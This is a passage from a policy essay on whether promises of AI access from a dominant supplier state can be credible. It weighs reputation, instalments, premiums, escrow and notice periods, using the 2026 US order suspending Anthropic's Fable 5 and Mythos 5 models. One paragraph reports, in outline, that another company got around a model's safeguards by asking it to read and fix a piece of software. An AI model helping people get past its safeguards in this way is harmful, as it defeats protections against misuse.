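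Patell and Guest doubt that the loss of reputation would be large enough to stop a dominant state from breaking its promise. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the harm a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for breaking a public promise. At home, American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if they benefited from the breach. Abroad, a dominant state might no longer need other countries, or might care little about its later dealings with them. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which suggests that audience costs can make a reassurance believable, but no survey can show how people would react once their country had become dominant.

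Even with a decisive AI advantage, the United States would probably still lose something by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest point out that it could use its AI to outgrow its rivals peacefully and keep its good name, instead of ruling the world as a tyrant. But they think this would probably not be enough by itself to make the promise credible.

### How uncertainty makes reassurance easier

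Rivals don't need complete reassurance. In Patell and Guest's model of the type shift problem, a restrained state turns aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage. A rival would lose c in a war now and V if the state trampled it later. It therefore has no reason to start a war as long as

p ≤ c / V.

If a war would cost it 20 and trampling would cost it 200, it can tolerate a risk of 10%.

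The same comparison shows why uncertainty about the technology helps. Suppose rivals think there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60% chance that the United States would then trample them. The overall risk is 15%, above the 10% they could tolerate. The United States might lower the 60% figure by appointing leaders known for restraint, keeping up regular diplomacy and giving Congress more control over first strikes. If these measures cut it to 30%, the overall risk would fall to 7.5% and rivals would have no reason to start a war. But if rivals were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the same measures would leave the overall risk at 30%, which is still too high.

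Rivals may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case they need the promise to hold only until they catch up or develop a strength of their own.

### From restraint to access

Recipients can use the same rule when a supplier offers them lasting access. Suppose a country would spend 20 to keep its own AI programme, and would lose 60 if it gave the programme up and the supplier then cut it off. It should accept the offer if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below one third. That is more than three times the risk that the rival in the previous example could tolerate, because losing an AI service does less harm than losing a country's independence.

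The power shift and type shift problems both apply to access. Paying upfront would again prove little about a supplier's intentions. A supplier might fund training and translation in recipient countries and give their ministries generous discounts, but one that planned to exploit the countries' dependence would be at least as willing to do this as one that meant to keep its promises.

A supplier usually gains less by breaking a promise of access than by breaking a promise of restraint. If it withholds AI from a friendly country of five million people, it may gain little more than some spare computing power, so a smaller penalty could deter it. But the penalty may also be smaller, because providing last year's model or raising the price would not make the supplier look like a tyrant. Its own citizens might even approve if it said it was saving computing power for their hospitals.

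A state can keep a promise of restraint by doing nothing, but it must keep working to provide access. This matters for several of Patell and Guest's proposals. They suggest, for instance, building AI systems that will not help attack other countries, so that the United States could not trample them even if it wanted to. Taking abilities away from a supplier, however, does not ensure that it delivers a service. Giving the legislature more control can even make access less secure. Inaction by the legislature would block an attack that needed its approval, but it would also end foreign access if the legislature had to approve the money every year.

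A recipient that has closed its AI programme also needs the promise to last, because it falls further behind every year, while a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance for only a few years. Finally, the recipient has less bargaining power. A rival that does not trust the United States can threaten war, but a recipient can only refuse the offer, and it cannot easily do that once it has accepted and become dependent.

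### Safety, misuse and the wish to stay ahead

A supplier might cut off access because the AI system behaves dangerously, because people might misuse it, or because the supplier wants to stay ahead of other countries. The supplier can cite security in all three cases, so recipients have to judge its motives partly from who loses access and what would restore it.

| Reason for cutting access | Who would be expected to lose it | When it would be expected to return |
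|---|---|---|
| The system is unsafe | Everyone, including the supplier's own citizens | Once the developers have fixed it |
| People might misuse it | Users whom the supplier cannot vet or monitor, in any country | Once the safeguards are better or the users have passed vetting |
| The supplier wants to stay ahead | Foreigners, including harmless ones | Once others have caught up anyway |

An access promise could reasonably treat the first two as excusable interruptions. The third would be a breach, because recipients gave up building their own AI in return for access.

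Anthropic said it restricted its Claude Mythos models to prevent misuse. In April 2026 it considered the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview too powerful for a broad release, so it offered the model only to selected companies, to give them time to strengthen their defences, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Its successor, Mythos 5, was available to about 50 organisations, as Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reported. Anthropic had not promised these models to everyone, so it broke no promise. But a state guaranteed access to a supplier's "best systems" would want to know whether that included models offered to only 50 organisations.

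Fable 5 was the version for the general public. It had extra safeguards, and when someone asked it about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, an older model answered instead, according to Ghaffary and Eastland. These limits applied to all users and did not shut out foreigners.

### Why the United States stopped access to Fable 5

The order that led Anthropic to disable both models arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, a few days after their release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter cited national security but gave no details. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could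 not reliably determine its users' nationality. Its older models remained available. Until then, American export controls on AI had largely covered chips and other hardware, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*.

The government seems to have acted mainly on a report that another company had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic understood the method to be essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It replied that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter urging the government to lift the order. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials were worried about a group linked to China that had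 supposedly gained access to Mythos, which might have let a rival copy the model's abilities. Anthropic says officials never raised this with it.

These explanations imply different motives. If the government was worried about criminals, barring only foreigners made little sense, because an American could misuse the model just as easily. Barring foreigners made sense if the worry was that China would copy the model. But export controls are rules about foreign access, so officials may have singled out foreigners only because they had no other legal tool. Barring everyone from Britain and Japan was also a very broad measure for stopping one group of hackers.

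The government's next steps fit a security motive better than a wish to keep foreigners behind. On 26 June the Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, so foreigners could use Fable 5 again within three weeks of losing access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had promised to act against security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

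The motives may have been mixed, however. When he announced the decision, Lutnick also said he wanted to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 returned only for vetted American organisations, which could have been a security measure or a way to favour American users. At the government's request, OpenAI also released its GPT-5.6 Sol model in late June first to partners that the administration had approved. Foreign governments would have found it hard to tell whether officials approved those partners because they were safe or because they were American.

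The order cut off Americans as well as foreigners, which probably gave the government more reason to settle the matter quickly. If AI companies learn to check nationality reliably, a later order could affect only foreigners, and fewer voters would object.

The way the government made the decision should worry recipients more than the reasons it gave. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been no interagency review of the order and that none was necessary. Hoefer notes that the government has no published standard for which test results should lead to which restrictions.

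Hoefer distinguishes two standards that a government might adopt for restricting models. Under the first, it would restrict a model only if that model gave an adversary significantly more than the adversary could get elsewhere. Under the second, it would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models had the same ability. Nearly every frontier model could qualify under the second standard, so a supplier could use it to excuse almost any cut-off. Hoefer still takes the argument for it seriously, because a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread. The second standard is also easier to apply, because officials need not know what every other model can do.

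### How other countries reacted

The European Commission said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Canada's leader saw the order as evidence that relying on a few powerful American companies is dangerous, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund told Computer Weekly that recent events had undermined the trust behind many of today's technological dependencies. The order therefore worried close allies of the United States, not just countries that might one day become its enemies.

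European researchers disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build capable models of its own, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for a joint effort like the one that created Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build models to compete with Mythos or Fable. He preferred to secure access through contracts and link it to investment in data centres. He also proposed threatening trade measures if the United States broke the contracts, which would in effect back American promises with the threat of retaliation as well as reputation.

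Some evidence supports his doubts about building an alternative. Semafor reported that investors were about to value France's leading AI company, Mistral, at about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's estimated value. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had fallen far behind in the previous two years, and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough power stations. Building an alternative would take years, as it did after the American export restrictions of the 1970s, and the supplier might lose little business in the meantime. The reactions were also only statements made within days of the order, so they are evidence of lost trust but not of customers leaving.

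None of these decisions required a decisive advantage. The United States withdrew access while it still had rivals, mostly for security reasons. A promise of access to the newest systems could therefore fail long before any country became dominant. A promise limited to slightly older systems might be safer, since Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

### Catching up and switching suppliers

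One reason for optimism is that the lead may be small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years.

A six-month lead can last for decades if both sides advance at the same pace. Such a small gap helps recipients mainly because it leaves them a good substitute. A system that is six months older may be almost as useful to a tax office, but it may not be for defending a power grid against the newest hacking tools. The gap would matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development, which is when Patell and Guest expect a small lead to grow.

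A supplier may also be more reluctant to let foreigners use a model when its lead is narrow, because a rival might be able to catch up by studying the model's answers. A supplier twenty years ahead might not mind sharing systems that were five years old.

If the supplier expects to be beyond punishment only for a while, the prospect of later punishment still deters it somewhat, as it does when customers need years to build an alternative. But for that punishment to happen, the recipients would have to remain determined to leave after years of relying on the supplier that had cheated them.

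Competition between companies protects recipients from government restrictions only if the companies answer to different governments. A country that buys from both Anthropic and OpenAI can turn to one if the other raises its prices or goes bankrupt, but not if Washington restricts both, as it did in June 2026 when it limited access to new models from each company. A Chinese supplier would be beyond the reach of an American order, but the country would then depend on another powerful government, and Washington has already warned some partners against joining both American and Chinese AI initiatives.

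Scher and colleagues suggest a different arrangement, in which the United States and China would jointly stop the development of more powerful AI, and other states that joined could gain access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Cutting off a member without good reason would endanger an agreement that both powers relied on for their own safety. This might protect recipients better than a promise from one of the two powers, though both could still agree to exclude a state. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

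### What a dominant state might still want

A dominant state might still want willing partners. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to conquer the world, which they attribute to ethical, political and normative constraints. This is some evidence that a state with a large military lead can restrain itself, although the monopoly lasted only four years and the US arsenal was small for much of that time.

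The same period gives much less reason for optimism about access. The United States did not attack Britain or Canada, but it denied them access to the atomic bomb they had helped develop. Its leaders evidently saw no contradiction between treating these countries as friends and withholding the technology. A dominant AI supplier might likewise respect other countries' independence and still keep its best systems for itself.

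Reputation protects the recipients of any supply promise only as far as the supplier still needs something from them. AI may reduce that need by replacing foreign engineers, analysts and perhaps some soldiers. It could less easily replace military bases, mineral deposits or a neighbour's help with export controls, although a dominant state might be able to take some of these by force.

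## Can a supply promise be designed so that reputation is enough?

The terms of a promise affect how much the supplier gains by breaking it, how much it loses afterwards and how easily others can recognise the breach. In the running example, a supplier that earns 10 a year from honest dealing keeps its word as long as a breach would gain it no more than 90. Suppose it may face any of these situations:

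- an ordinary price shock, in which it could gain 120 by selling the promised computing power elsewhere
- an existential stake, in which ending delivery would gain it 300, mostly in safety
- a final stake, in which a breach would gain it only 30, but it sees an 80% chance that nobody could punish it and so expects to lose only 18

Without special terms, it would break its promise in every one of them.

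### Splitting one large temptation into four

Suppose a supplier promises AI systems for a country's hospitals, tax offices, laboratories and power grid, and in return the country agrees to close its four AI training centres. If the country closes all four and then waits for a single delivery, the supplier doesn't deliver, because it would gain 200 by withholding all the systems and lose only 90.

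The two sides could instead exchange a quarter each year, one system for one closed centre. Each year the supplier could gain 50 by withholding that year's system, but it would lose 90, so it delivers. Even a purely selfish supplier may therefore deliver all four systems. Starting small, by contrast, is meant to expose a bad supplier while little is at stake.

The country has to divide its concessions too. If it closes all four centres in the first year, the supplier can then refuse to deliver all four systems. Refusing saves the supplier 50 now and 50 in each of the next three years, a total worth about 172 today. Some dealings must also continue after the fourth delivery. Otherwise the supplier has nothing to lose by withholding the last system. Expecting this, the country would keep the last centre open, so the supplier would have no reason to deliver the third system either, and so on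 back to the first.

The split fails if the supplier can break all four promises at once. If the systems run on the supplier's own computers, it can deliver each one on time, wait until the last centre has closed, and switch everything off on the same day. It then gains 200 again but still loses only 90, because the country can end the relationship only once. Four separate contracts would not help if one government order could stop them all.

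Instalments therefore work best when the supplier can't take back what it has delivered. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recommend that states store fallback models at home as weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and keep enough computing capacity to run them. They estimate that this capacity would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A supplier that handed over one set of weights a year could later withhold only the next one. It would also lose control over how recipients used the models, so it might agree to hand over only older ones.

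In a price shock, irreversible instalments keep the supplier's temptation to break its promise small at each delivery. They help less when the stake is existential, because the danger may come from a single model, and dividing up the other deliveries doesn't make that model safer. When the stake is final, the supplier may withhold whatever it hasn't yet delivered, but the recipient keeps what it has already received.

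Scher and colleagues outline a gradual exchange between the United States and China. The two countries would begin with joint declarations, then send each other yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, then test ways of verifying limits, and only then accept binding ones. Neither country would have to give up much before seeing how the other behaved.

### Prices and premiums

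If the promised price follows the market price, the supplier gains less by selling elsewhere. In the coffee trade, unexpected price rises did not increase defaults on contracts with such prices. But the recipient loses some protection against high prices, which may be part of why it wanted the promise. A compromise could be to raise the promised price by three quarters of any rise in the market price. Market-linked pricing works better for computing power, which has a market price, than for a model that only one company sells.

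The recipient could also pay the supplier a premium, which makes later dealings worth more to the supplier. The table compares the supplier's gain from breach with its expected loss, first with no special terms and then with each of these measures.

| Terms | Price shock | Existential stake | Final stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | 120 against 90: breaks | 300 against 90: breaks | 30 against 18: breaks |
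| Price covers three quarters of a rise | 30 against 90: keeps | 300 against 90: breaks | 30 against 18: breaks |
| Premium of 10 a year | 120 against 180: keeps | 300 against 180: breaks | 30 against 36: keeps |

For the supplier to keep its promise under the existential stake, the premium would have to be about 23 a year, more than twice what the supplier earns from honest dealing without the premium. If the supplier were certain to escape punishment, no premium would be enough.

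A premium also has to benefit whoever decides whether to stop the supply. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes withdrawing their services commercially unattractive. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department made that decision, while the revenue went to Anthropic. Recipients may get more protection by giving the supplier's government something it values, such as help with export controls, and keeping the right to withdraw it.

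### One promise to many recipients

Suppose a supplier has made separate promises to four countries and would lose 90 by cutting off any one of them. If a shortage meant it would gain 120 from each country it cut off, it would break all four promises. Now suppose the promise is joint, so that all four countries stop cooperating if the supplier cuts off any of them. Cutting off one country would then gain it 120 and lose it 360, so it would not single one out. But cutting off all four would gain it 480 for the same loss of 360, so it would still do that. A joint promise therefore protects a country against being singled out, but gives it much less protection against an order to cut off all foreign buyers.

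The other three also have to carry out the threat, although each would rather keep its own access. Patell and Guest describe a precedent for making punishment automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Recipients could similarly agree that their duties to the supplier lapse after a breach unless they vote to keep them. This would make it harder to forgive a breach by doing nothing.

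The supplier can weaken such a group by offering exemptions to some of its members. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), governments at the G7 tried to renegotiate a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend exemptions for allies. Such exemptions would help the allies, but they would also let the supplier cut off everyone else without losing the partners it values most.

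### Excuses, reasons and notice

A published list of excusable interruptions makes it easier to recognise a breach. The list might excuse an interruption for a dangerous fault if the supplier also withdraws the system at home, or for a shortage if the supplier cuts every customer's share by the same proportion. The 1975 grain guarantee similarly tied export restrictions to a stated level of American supply. If clear rules raised the chance of recognising a breach from 50% to 90%, the limit on the supplier's gain would rise from 45 to 81. Reputation would then be enough for a shortage worth 60, but not for the larger temptations.

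Others must also be able to check the supplier's reasons for interrupting access. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, a state whose conduct another member questions must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A state that takes emergency action against somebody else's AI project must explain its purpose publicly and say when it will stop. An AI supplier could accept similar duties whenever it interrupts access. If publishing the evidence could help attackers, for example by describing a flaw in a model's safeguards, testers from several countries could examine it in confidence instead.

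The hardest clause to write is the security exception. If it covers anything the supplier considers necessary for its security, it may excuse the cut-off that recipients fear. If the supplier expects an 80% chance that other states will accept its excuse, its expected loss falls from 90 to 18, as it did under the final stake, even though the supplier is far from dominance.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets members take action they consider necessary to protect their essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it could review whether such an emergency existed. In 2022 other panels found that no such emergency justified American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States rejected the rulings and said it alone could judge its own security. A careful definition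 of an emergency therefore helps outsiders recognise a false excuse, but does not make the supplier accept their judgment.

Domestic law can also leave the exception open. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued after the June order that without a comprehensive federal AI law, the US government could regulate AI companies only by stretching tools such as export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to publish their criteria for restricting models and to consult allies first. They warn that even the possibility of a cut-off may drive customers away. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

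It is better to let the supplier interrupt delivery for security reasons, but make it pay each time, than to leave out the exception. Without an exception, a supplier that faced a real danger would probably break the promise anyway, or refuse to make it. If each payment were 50, the supplier would not invent an emergency to gain 30, but would still stop deliveries to avoid a loss of 300. Recipients would get compensation and could keep dealing with the supplier. However, a supplier that no longer fears punishment may refuse to pay.

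A notice period gives recipients time to prepare and reduces the gain from cutting supply if the temptation is short-lived. A supplier that must give a year's notice has little to gain by cutting supply over a price shock it expects to last six months. In an existential crisis the supplier may not wait, but then everyone can see that it has broken the promise.

The notice period should depend on how long recipients need to replace the supplier. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that switching to another chip may mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, even if the new chip is nominally equivalent. The notice period should also reflect stocks of hardware and the time recipients need to approve a new supplier or build new capacity. A tax office that can already run two models might need only weeks, while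 a country that has to build data centres could need years.

### Valuables held in escrow

An escrow is collateral that an independent third party holds and returns only if the supplier keeps its promise. If the deposit is worth E, the condition for keeping the promise becomes

G ≤ F + E.

A deposit of 30 would be enough for the price shock, and one of 210 for the existential stake. A deposit of only 12 would be enough for the final stake, provided that the third party could still withhold it from a supplier that had become dominant. The deposit supplements reputation but does not strengthen it.

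Patell and Guest consider backing the American promise of restraint with a deposit held in escrow, which could be money, other assets or computing power. One difficulty is deciding when to return it, because the United States could wait until it had recovered the deposit and then break its promise. Their most promising answer is to keep American AI chips permanently in a country over which the United States has little control. Americans could still use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach.

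If the promise is to provide access, the recipients could host the chips themselves and perhaps use them to run their own services after a breach. But they might then falsely claim a breach to keep the chips. A neutral host would have less reason to do so, but it would find it hard to resist pressure from the supplier if its own hospitals also depended on the supplier's AI. It might therefore be safer for an international panel to decide whether a breach had occurred and for several countries to hold the chips.

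The deposit may also be too small. Like a loss of reputation, it deters an aggressive state in Patell and Guest's model only if it is at least as large as the gain from dominance, and few governments would agree to put up that much. The power shift problem also applies, because a deposit equal to 10% of a country's yearly income would equal only 1% after its economy had grown tenfold. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

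A dominant state might also take its deposit back by force. If it had an even chance of succeeding, the deposit would have to be twice as large to have the same effect. The host could make recovering the deposit harder by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed a breach. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today. Escrow may be more realistic for access promises, where the gain from breach is usually smaller.

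Another approach is to keep the supplier from becoming too powerful to punish. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes using controls on AI chips to assure other states that a country's AI development will not upset the balance of power or undermine their nuclear deterrents. This would mainly reassure nuclear powers. It would protect other recipients only if a more even balance of power meant that the supplier needed their cooperation.

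### What recipients get back if supply stops

The withdrawal rules in current proposals for AI agreements mostly protect the remaining members from the state that leaves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that limits the computing power used to train AI, and assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He recommends that members be free to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about four months, and members would need time to respond if a state outside the treaty started building one.

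Four months is very little time for a recipient that has closed its own AI programme. Even if it could build a data centre that quickly, it would still have to find engineers and train a model. Scher and colleagues' draft requires twelve months' notice, but it also requires a withdrawing state to give up its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. That requirement makes sense in a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, but a recipient that left because its promised access had stopped would lose its own hardware too, while a dominant supplier could probably ignore the requirement.

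Neither proposal's withdrawal terms compensate members for lost supply. Ordinary contracts may not help either. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers who lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 usually had no contractual remedy, because the company was obeying a legal order. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of continued access and rights to buy a fallback. So the promise would have to bind the supplier's government as well as its companies.

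An access promise could go further by letting the recipient immediately regain the right to develop its own AI if supply stopped. The recipient could also keep the service during the notice period, receive the weights of the last model it had used, and claim the deposit. In the earlier example, keeping an AI programme cost 20 and a cut-off caused a loss of 60, so a country could accept a cut-off risk of up to one third. If these terms halved the loss to 30, it could accept a risk of up to two thirds.

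Such terms also make the threat to leave more believable, because the recipient has something to fall back on. Since the supplier might refuse to hand over the weights after a breach, it would have to deliver them beforehand, perhaps encrypted, with a third party holding the key. The right to rebuild is worth most to a country that has kept some engineers and data centres, because one that closed everything ten years earlier might be unable to use the right when it regained it.
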